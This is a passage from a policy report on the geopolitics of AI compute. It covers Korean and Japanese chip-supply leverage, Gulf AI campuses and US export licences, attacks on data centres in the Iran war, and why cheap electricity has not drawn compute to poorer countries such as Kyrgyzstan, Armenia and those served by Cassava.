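The South Korean company Naver announced in January 2026 that it had finished a cluster of 4,000 B200s, equal to about 10,000 H100s and nearly twice the size of Isambard-AI. In June, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy listed South Korea with Australia and Italy among American allies that had "no major publicly known operational AI chip concentrations at all", a claim that was too strong if taken literally.

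The statement was right, and still is, if "major" means large enough for frontier training. The state's first 10,104 GPUs are equivalent to about 22,000 H100s. Together they would make a machine nearly as large as Germany's JUPITER, but several cloud companies host them in separate data centres. The 10,000 GPUs in the second purchase are also split, among three operators. SK Group and Amazon's cloud division are building an American-run 100-megawatt data centre in Ulsan, with the first part due in 2027.

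The promised GPUs would change this quickly if even one corporate buyer installed its whole share at one site, since 50,000 B200s have as much computing power as 125,000 H100s. The government's own 50,000 GPUs are the least likely to be installed at a single site.

### What Korea could withhold

An AI processor is idle much of the time while data reaches it, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. A packaging company then mounts several stacks beside the processor. A B200 needs this memory to work and has eight stacks.

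Only three companies make advanced HBM in quantity. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 SK Hynix had 57% of the market, Samsung 22% and the American company Micron 21%. If the two Korean companies stopped deliveries, Nvidia, AMD and Google would between them lose up to four-fifths of their HBM supply and would have to stop making most of their AI chips within weeks or months. Micron couldn't fill the gap, because a new memory factory takes years to build. Outside the United States and China, the only other countries in this position are Taiwan and the Netherlands.

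South Korea would also suffer immediately. It exported about $173 billion of chips in 2025, nearly a quarter of all its exports. At the price Mistral paid, the 260,000 GPUs are worth around $16 billion. A dispute that halted all chip exports would cost South Korea that much in five weeks. A ban on HBM exports alone would cost less, but SK Hynix makes much of its profit from HBM.

The United States could also retaliate against South Korea's chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix can't run their factories for long without American machines, parts and engineers. They need American permission to bring equipment into their large plants in China, and since the end of 2025 they have had to get it annually. South Korea also relies on some 28,500 American troops for its defence. A South Korean president seems very unlikely to risk all this over late GPU deliveries.

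The companies would resist as well. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, stress that hosting a supplier's headquarters or factories does not by itself give a government control. Seoul has export laws it could use against Samsung and SK Hynix, but the two companies' interests align with those of their customers. SK Group is due to receive 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, and in June SK Hynix signed a multiyear technology partnership with Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA поможет SK hynix, Naver, Doosan, SK Telecom и LG расширить ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026).

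Neither government appears to have publicly made supplies of chip inputs conditional on access to AI chips. Companies have come closer, using memory as an inducement. On 1 October 2025, at a meeting with President Lee Jae-myung, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements for Samsung and SK to supply its Stargate data centres with memory, up to 900,000 wafers a month. The same package included plans for OpenAI data centres in Korea. Four weeks later, Nvidia promised GPUs to five recipients, including Samsung and SK, which make its memory. There is no public evidence that Seoul demanded this in return, but Nvidia was short of memory and probably considered its suppliers when deciding which country to favour.

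### What Japan could withhold, and what happened in 2019

Japan's role in chip supply is spread across many companies little known outside the industry. Japanese firms make around nine-tenths of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids that chipmakers use to print circuits. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply photoresists for the most advanced chips. Ibiden makes the small circuit boards on which Nvidia's processors sit. METI supports some of these suppliers under the same Act that pays for Sakura's GPUs, and its list of approved plans includes Ibiden, Canon and the packaging-materials company Resonac. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main photoresist makers.

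If Japan halted photoresist exports, the effects would come quickly, because photoresists spoil within months and factories can't store years of supply. The halt would affect TSMC in Taiwan first, then Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. It would affect American companies only through these suppliers, so Japan would have to harm its neighbours to put pressure on the United States.

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to Korea of three chip materials, including photoresists and hydrogen fluoride. Korean chip production never stopped, partly because Japan kept granting licences. But the Korean government paid for domestic replacements, and customers looked for other suppliers. By 2022 Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by more than four-fifths. Japan lifted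 the restrictions in March 2023, but its exporters did not get all of their business back.

A supplier can use such a threat perhaps once before its customers start building alternatives. HBM and advanced photoresists are harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride, so developing alternatives would take longer, but American companies have far more money to spend on it than Korea did.

The United States largely controls how Japan and South Korea use their power over China. Since December 2024, an American rule has required licences for shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, even when the memory is made in South Korea. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, after the United States asked it to. Neither country got a guaranteed supply of AI chips in exchange.

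Their supplies did not protect them from the Fable 5 order of June 2026 either. It lasted nineteen days, too short for any shortage to matter. Memory would give Korea more leverage in a long dispute, because a president who wanted to withhold GPUs from Korea for a year would first need to find Nvidia another source of HBM.

### Running and training without American help

Domestic operators run most of the state-supported clusters in both countries, so an American order to a cloud company would not shut them down. Korea could also keep adding some inference capacity with chips from FuriosaAI and Rebellions, as long as TSMC and Samsung were still allowed to make them. Japan has no AI chip that sells in comparable numbers, although its start-up Preferred Networks designs an AI chip and the state-backed chipmaker Rapidus hopes to begin mass production in 2027.

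South Korea is ahead in training models for now. LG has a good open-weight model, and the corporate clusters could soon give Korean developers far more compute than the state contest does, if Samsung or SK chose to use them for training instead of designing chips and running factories. Noetra won't have its own cluster until 2028, but Japan's government is prepared to spend up to $6 billion on this one developer, and no Korean team has that kind of backing.

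## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have used their cheap power, empty land and state investment funds to negotiate for American AI chips on a scale that few allies have attempted. Unlike South Korea and Japan, they make no parts that are essential to American chip designers. The UAE is further ahead in both negotiations and construction.

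### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States and named the Emirati company G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, which sells AI and cloud services.

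One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the other partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Oracle and OpenAI are to operate the cluster. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides the networking and security equipment. SoftBank helps to finance OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will reach 1,000 megawatts in the first quarter of 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. It would then have about 2 million H100-equivalents, nine times as many as the EU's seven gigafactories must have when they open. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the site would hold about 2% of it.

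None of this seems to be running yet. The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) still gave the end of the year as the opening date, and so did EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) in late October. On 23 November, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction. At about 2 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU, 200 megawatts would power 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running that many in December 2025.

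Electricity could limit the later phases. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The finished cluster could do much more than that, since it would have one H100-equivalent for every five or six of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents. Most of its work will therefore have to come from abroad, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a future export.

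### American and Emirati capacity

Under the preliminary terms that Reuters reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of them would go to G42, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said at the time that American companies would operate the campus's data centres.

Even G42's fifth is only partly for Emirati use. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI uses them. It also reads the reported agreements as letting "G42 and/or Oracle" buy 100,000 chips a year, so it isn't clear whose allowance the cluster's chips count against. If it is G42's, most of that allowance will go to chips that run an American company's models.

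The UAE would have firmer control over a cluster that a ministry or the armed forces owned and ran, or over the part of G42's cloud that serves Emirati customers. G42 and the government have not published the size of either. Microsoft's project is probably the largest in operation among those of known size.

### What the UAE gave for its licences

G42 used to work closely with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure it began to strip out its Chinese equipment in 2023, and in April 2024 Microsoft bought $1.5 billion of its shares and took a seat on its board. In the 2025 agreement, the UAE itself promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

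The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Based on Epoch's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, matching the first gigawatt would cost $38 billion and matching the whole campus would cost $190 billion. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which is also an investor in the campus at Fouju in France, has raised $49 billion for AI, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. That would cover the first gigawatt but only about a quarter of the full commitment, though loans could pay for much of the rest.

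The United States then released chips in stages.

| Date | Recipient | Approved | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | about 7,000 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | about 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 87,500 |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 87,500 |
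| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, eight American companies | no licence needed | no fixed limit |

Microsoft had installed the first batch of chips by November 2025. There is no reliable public count of how many of their 35,000 approved chips G42 and Humain have received. G42's approval came six months after the agreement and covered about a third of one year's promised allowance, which would fill 70 of the first 200 megawatts. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the approval, meant to keep China from obtaining the chips or access to them.

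### The exemption that expires in April 2027

The rule in the last row of the table, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE into a group of countries that the United States trusts with sensitive goods. The group includes NATO countries and other allies, but not Israel or Saudi Arabia. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), the UAE is the only member that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

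The UAE got less access to AI chips than its new status suggests. Sellers still need a licence to ship them to the UAE unless the buyer and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers all Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also names eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. MGX isn't on the list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve the company.

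G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, and their approval lapses automatically on 6 April 2027. To stay on the list, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The Commerce Secretary would decide on a new application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

G42 seems to take the first option seriously. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that by September G42 executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Such a sale would mean the UAE was securing its chip supply by selling control of the company it had set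 up to use the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the upgrade as recognition of the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 war with Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion or misuse of sensitive American technology. Separately, it notes that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

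### Humain's targets

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund with about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants the company to become the world's third-largest AI provider, after the United States and China. It plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

Humain quickly signed up well-known partners. AMD agreed in 2025 to a joint project of 500 megawatts, xAI planned a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, and Amazon's cloud division promised to invest over $5 billion with the company. Humain had to give Washington much the same assurances as G42 did, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that it won't buy from Huawei.

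Construction is at a much earlier stage than the partnerships suggest.

| Project | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts | construction began by September 2026 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | out to tender in October 2026 |
| Humain's largest campus | 6 gigawatts | contractor chosen for the infrastructure in September 2026 |
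| Expansion with Nvidia | up to 84 megawatts | first chips due in the last quarter of 2026 |

The first three entries come from the trade publication MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Adding up the sizes could count some capacity twice, because Nvidia's chips may go into one of the other sites.

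Fifty of the 84 megawatts in Humain's deal with Nvidia are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the total at about 27,000 GPUs, a mix of Blackwells and newer Rubins. Humain, unlike G42, has no exemption from licensing. A Rubin is more than three times as fast as a Blackwell, so if half of the GPUs are Rubins, Humain will probably need approval for more than the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

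Humain's operating capacity is hard to establish. Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Even if Humain had owned all of them and filled them with AI chips, it would have had to quadruple that capacity to meet its 2030 target.

Amazon is building a $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported in August that it was ready to launch this year, and ServerNews gives December as the date. Like Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, it will add compute in the country that is not under national control.

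### Paying for it

At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch gives for Stargate UAE, 1.9 gigawatts would cost Humain about $72 billion. Humain can't count on the Public Investment Fund for all of that, because the fund has told its companies to rely on it less. Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for new data centres, and Amin wants to list the company's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

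Humain has also begun to borrow. On 8 November it signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, totalling $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Up to $293 million is for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt (Nexithon Technologies, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs*, 2026).

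Twenty-five megawatts would power about 8,000 GPUs at the ratio in Humain's plan with Nvidia. They would cost around $480 million at the price Mistral paid, so the loan may cover only part of the purchase. Spending more on the grid than on chips makes sense, because a substation lasts for decades and a GPU bought before its data centre is ready loses value in a warehouse. But it also leaves Humain with little computing capacity to rent out for some time.

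The loans and the planned fund together come to about 4% of the cost of the 2030 target. Humain may still be able to raise the rest, since investors can borrow against such money and Aramco, the state oil company, owns 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon. Finding customers may be harder. Amin says that Humain will invest only in companies that do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom, so its investments would help pay for demand as well as supply.

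Humain is unlikely to reach third place. Its planned 1.9 gigawatts would be half of one per cent of the world total that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, and less than a quarter of its forecast for France. The whole campus that includes Stargate UAE would also be larger. If Amin means third place among companies rather than countries, Humain would have to overtake several hyperscalers that each already own far more compute than it plans to build.

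### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged three of Amazon's data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the company's updates.

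In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE. It included a map of the site, whose location was not public, and the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also attacked.

The war endangered shipping as well, because ships can enter or leave the Gulf only through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran. Epoch AI concluded on 10 April that a long crisis there probably wouldn't derail the worldwide growth of AI compute, but that it could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Chips could be flown in, since a hundred thousand GPUs in their racks weigh about 2,000 tonnes, which a few dozen cargo flights could carry. Transformers, generators and cooling plant are much heavier and normally come by sea. Abu Dhabi's main ports are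 inside the Gulf, but Saudi Arabia can bring equipment for Oxagon through the Red Sea.

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the companies working on the Abu Dhabi campus took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting and continued building. The same article notes that the Gulf projects also depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI. Those partners can send their engineers elsewhere if staff refuse to work in the Gulf or insurance becomes too expensive.

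The damage to finance is harder to separate from earlier problems. Saudi Arabia was already cutting spending, and G42 had reason to seek American shareholders even in peacetime. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens. Humain says its timetable has not changed.

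### Data centres as targets

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Iran had already behaved this way. It could hurt an American company by hitting a building in the UAE, a far easier target than one in Virginia, and it may have expected a milder response than to an attack on American soil.

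The costs favour the attacker. An Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while one gigawatt of AI compute costs over $30 billion. An attacker can also force the chips to shut down without hitting them, by destroying the transformers or cooling units, which usually stand outdoors. A replacement for a large transformer can take a year or more to arrive.

The two countries face different risks from Iran because of distance. Al Dhafra, in the UAE, is about 250 kilometres from Iran's coast. Oxagon, in Saudi Arabia, is roughly 1,300 kilometres away. Iran's larger missiles and long-range drones can still reach it, but air defences have much more time to react.

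Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus because of the war. Four said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials were also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, drone and missile interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

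Spreading out the other 4 gigawatts would limit what Iran could destroy with one attack. It would do little harm to inference, which is most of what an exporter of AI services would sell, but it would make the campus less suitable for the largest training runs. Building underground protects the chips, but a 100-megawatt data centre inside a mountain still has to get rid of 100 megawatts of heat, so some of its cooling equipment has to stay outside.

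A large American data centre might protect its host country, since it gives the United States one more reason to defend the country. This didn't deter Iran from attacking in March, when it was already at war with the United States, but it might do more to deter an attack in a dispute that the United States would otherwise stay out of.

### Who needs whom

The Gulf states appear to be gaining influence over American AI companies. MGX was one of the first investors in OpenAI's American Stargate project and owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi and that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion. An AI company that needs this much money every year and can't get enough power connected in the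 United States has good reasons to accommodate Abu Dhabi.

But MGX's $49 billion is around 7% of what the largest American technology companies are spending on AI compute this year. Minority investors can't tell OpenAI what to do with its models, and if they sold their shares, OpenAI could look for money elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms. Stargate UAE's gigawatt would also be a useful but replaceable part of OpenAI's compute.

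Stargate UAE's financing further weakens the host's bargaining position. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a host country usually gains bargaining power once a foreign company has built a mine there, because the company can't take the mine away. At Stargate UAE, G42 is constructing the buildings and probably owns the chips. If the partners fell out, OpenAI would have to find other compute and perhaps pay a penalty, while G42 would be left with tens of billions of dollars' worth of ageing GPUs and would need new tenants. Microsoft and Amazon are more exposed to the obsolescing bargain because they have put their own money into Gulf data centres.

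The other view is that the Gulf states host American compute on terms that Washington can change at any time. The licence rules support this view. The July exemption came into force on the day the Bureau of Industry and Security released it, four days before its formal publication and without public consultation. The bureau could remove G42 just as quickly, and G42's approval ends in April even if the bureau does nothing.

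If G42 lost both the exemption and the involvement of Oracle and OpenAI, it could still run its installed chips for some time, as long as it had the passwords and enough engineers. But if G42 sells a majority stake to an American company, both the cluster's owner and its operator will be subject to American orders. Abu Dhabi would then control little more than the cluster's land and electricity.

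When the UAE rents out its chips, it mainly gives up the chance to train better models of its own. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and released it in 2023, when it was one of the best open-weight models. MBZUAI, a university in the city, has since published its own K2 models. The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 have about 21 times as much computing power as the Indian start-up Sarvam had for its models, and two and a half times as much as Mistral's new data centre. G42 would have to turn away paying customers to give Emirati researchers all of these chips for six months. The researchers could then train a model well beyond any they have made so far, though it would still be behind the frontier.

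Washington appears to have more leverage over compute than the Gulf states do. Much of the UAE's influence in Washington comes from other sources. The UAE received special export status after helping the United States in a war, and it could also offer an air base and over $1 trillion of investment in the American economy. Saudi Arabia hasn't received the same status. Mohammed Soliman, of the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Fortune that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

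### Compute and unelected rulers

A hereditary ruler heads each of the UAE's seven emirates, and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. Both countries' AI programmes have close ties to their ruling families. The National (2025) reported that the UAE's president and the crown princes of Abu Dhabi and Dubai attended the launch of Stargate UAE. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling Sheikh Tahnoun "a dear personal friend".

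Critics fear that AI compute will help such governments watch and control their people, and there is evidence that the governments intend to do so. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, to be a spying tool of the Emirati government. The app's makers denied this. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of passing users' data to Saudi Arabia, and Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for social media posts.

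Mass surveillance, however, needs far less computing power than a gigawatt campus provides. If each of the UAE's 11 million residents spent half an hour a day on the phone, and one H100 could transcribe a hundred hours of speech in an hour, transcribing all of it would take about 2,300 H100s, roughly a thousandth of what Stargate UAE is due to have. A government can carry out mass surveillance with a cluster that any rich country could buy, or with Huawei's chips, so refusing the UAE a gigawatt campus would not prevent it.

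The July rule is more relevant because it lets Emirati ministries and the armed forces buy American AI chips without a licence. An American operator can refuse to serve a customer who breaks its terms, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry in 2025, but no company could cut off a security service running an open-weight model on its own machines. The rule also made it easier to ship items that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category meant partly to keep policing equipment from governments that would abuse it. The rule's stated test for approving further companies is American national security and foreign policy interests, including each company's record of compliance.

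Large clusters could help the rulers more indirectly, by earning money. Oil revenue has long let Gulf governments tax their citizens lightly, and many political scientists think this weakens citizens' claim to a say in government. Selling AI services abroad could replace some of that revenue as oil income declines. AI agents could also take over work from officials, police and soldiers, whose cooperation every ruler now needs and who can sometimes refuse an order. The rulers would need capable models for this more than a large export business, and American companies currently own the best models.

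## Countries with little compute: why cheap electricity has not attracted it

Cheap electricity helped the Gulf states attract large clusters, but not every country with cheap power has attracted them. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), estimates the cost of producing AI compute in 85 countries and finds it lowest in Kyrgyzstan. Yet Kyrgyzstan has only 5 megawatts of data centres, about what Britain's Isambard-AI alone draws, and almost no foreign investment in them. The developing countries that attract the most investment are Malaysia, India and Brazil, all in the middle of the cost ranking.

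### What an hour on a GPU costs

In Lokshin's model, the cost of producing compute depends on electricity, hardware and the building. In simplified form, running one GPU for an hour in country j costs:

cⱼ = pⱼ × eⱼ + h + bⱼ

Here pⱼ is the price of a kilowatt-hour, and eⱼ is the electricity the GPU uses in an hour, including cooling, which takes more power in a hot country. The building costs bⱼ an hour and the hardware costs h, which has no country subscript because an Nvidia server costs about the same everywhere.

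An H100 bought for $25,000 and run continuously for three years costs 95 cents an hour. With its server and cooling, it draws about 1.6 kilowatts, which costs 8 cents an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A building that costs $10,000 per kilowatt and lasts twenty years adds 7 cents. The total is $1.10 an hour, of which the chip is 86%. Including the server and network equipment raises the hardware share to about 90%, which is Lokshin's figure.

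Production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%, because 90% of the cost hardly varies. Even free electricity would save the operator in this example 8 cents an hour. Lokshin also corrected the ranking for energy subsidies, because a low tariff funded by the state is not a real cost advantage.

### Delay, distrust and expensive loans

A foreign buyer also cares about where the compute is. Again in simplified form, the price that buyer i compares with other offers is:

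Pᵢⱼ = cⱼ × (1 + dᵢⱼ) × (1 + sᵢⱼ)

The term dᵢⱼ stands for network delay, which Lokshin treats as what economists call an iceberg cost, as if part of the product melted on the way to the customer. It is zero for training, where no user is waiting for an answer. For inference it grows with distance, though perhaps not by much. A signal takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Bishkek and back, which could matter in a voice conversation but not for an AI agent that works for an hour.

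The term sᵢⱼ is the "sovereignty premium", the extra cost a buyer assigns to compute in a country it distrusts. Suppose an hour on a GPU costs $1.00 in Kyrgyzstan and $1.15 in Germany. A German bank that adds a 20% premium treats the Kyrgyz price as $1.20 and buys at home, as it would with any premium above 15%. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all of the developing countries' potential exports.

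The cost of capital can be as big an obstacle as distrust. A local operator in a developing country may pay 10 percentage points more for capital than a hyperscaler does. On a $25,000 GPU, that adds $2,500 a year, or 29 cents an hour. Lokshin calculates the same figure and notes that it is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers, which implies a difference of about 7 cents an hour. Even with free electricity, the local operator would still have higher costs than a hyperscaler paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

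An American company can raise capital for a data centre more cheaply than a local firm can, and American customers already trust it. A poor country with cheap power is therefore more likely to host foreign-owned compute than to export its own.

### Where the model is weak

Some of the model's inputs are rough. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that the installed capacity figures are the author's own estimates. The grid reliability index combines a World Bank governance score with the author's judgement of each grid, so the model can't fully separate bad institutions from bad power supply. Distrust is even harder to measure, because companies rarely disclose what discount would persuade them to move their data to a city such as Bishkek.

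The model limits each country's output according to the size of its grid, but Lokshin based those limits on annual electricity consumption and population. Annual figures don't show that Kyrgyzstan, which gets most of its power from dams, has to import electricity in winter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts just over 4,700 server racks in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan combined. At 7 kilowatts per rack, which is typical for ordinary servers, they would draw about 33 megawatts.

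A single world price for hardware also assumes that everyone can buy it. A Kyrgyz company needs an American export licence for advanced AI chips, and if the United States refused, cheap electricity would not help. The inputs also leave out construction time, although Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's investment model suggests that opening a data centre late can cost more than expensive power.

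Lokshin's main conclusion still seems right, and other work supports it. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) links success in cloud exports to skilled workers, low regulatory friction and low risk. IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026) adds fibre networks, permits and access to finance. But it finds growing investment in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco despite unreliable power and connections, so a country can attract investment without meeting every condition.

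### Armenia's American cluster

Firebird, a San Francisco company whose founders are of Armenian descent, opened a data centre at Hrazdan, near Yerevan, in August 2026. The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory* lists its specification as 6,144 Nvidia B200s and 15 megawatts. Those GPUs are equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, nearly three times the size of Isambard-AI. Firebird may not have installed all of them by the opening, as Լազարյան's *Հայաստանում բացվել է Firebird-ի Արհեստական բանականության գործարանը* mentions only "more than a thousand" GPUs.

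The United States requires licences to export chips to Armenia because it feared they would be sent on to Russia. Getting even 64 H100s once took more than a year, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026). Firebird (2025) announced its first licence in November 2025. It received a second, for 41,000 GB300s, in February 2026 during a visit by Vice President JD Vance, according to Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*. The second licence alone covers more chips than the 35,000 that Washington had approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain, whose owner is far richer.

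With these licences, Firebird planned a $4 billion project with about 50,000 GPUs. This almost certainly won't put Armenia among the world's top five countries, although *Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026), from the country's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, says it will. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running twice as many Blackwell GPUs in December 2025.

Firebird has since raised its target to more than 70,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. Armenia's power stations generate only about 1 gigawatt on average, partly from Russian gas and partly from a nuclear plant that uses Russian fuel. The American cluster would therefore depend on Russian fuel for much of its electricity.

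Most of the capacity is for foreign customers, mainly American companies, and about 20% is reserved for domestic use (Taipei Times, 2026). The first named customer is the AI search company Perplexity. A fifth of 50,000 Blackwells would still be more than four times the capacity of Isambard-AI, a lot for a country of three million people. The Armenian state has so far committed to buying much less. The ministry announced in *$25 million investment to boost AI innovations in Armenia* (2026) that it would spend the $25 million over five years on Firebird compute for start-ups and researchers. At an assumed $2 per H100-equivalent hour, that pays for about 285 H100s running continuously, or 2% of the first site.

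Armenia's experience supports Lokshin's argument. It attracted a cluster without having the cheapest electricity, because the cluster's American owner, Firebird, could get licences from Washington and raise money from CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Nvidia also intends to invest. But Firebird must follow US government orders, so Armenia couldn't count on the cluster in a dispute with the United States. Firebird also needs customers besides Perplexity to fill the 300 megawatts.

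### Cassava in Africa

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, shows how hard it is to build AI capacity without a hyperscaler's money. In March 2025 it agreed with Nvidia to install GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. TechCentral reported a budget of up to $720 million and a first installation of 3,000 GPUs in South Africa. According to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025), the first cluster was due by June 2025.

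Cassava's Cape Town AI factory opened about a year late. Masiyiwa said in November 2025 that Cassava had recently acquired 12,000 GPUs (Mzekandaba, 2025, *Cassava's Cape-based AI factory makes headway*), but ITWeb found in May 2026 that the company was still preparing the site to go live.

The site filled quickly after it opened. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that it is running at full capacity and that Cassava is talking to Middle Eastern and American investors about raising up to $1 billion, mostly for GPUs. If Cassava had to pay 10 percentage points more than a hyperscaler to finance the full $1 billion, the difference would be $100 million a year, enough to buy about 1,700 more GPUs annually at the price Mistral paid for its chips.

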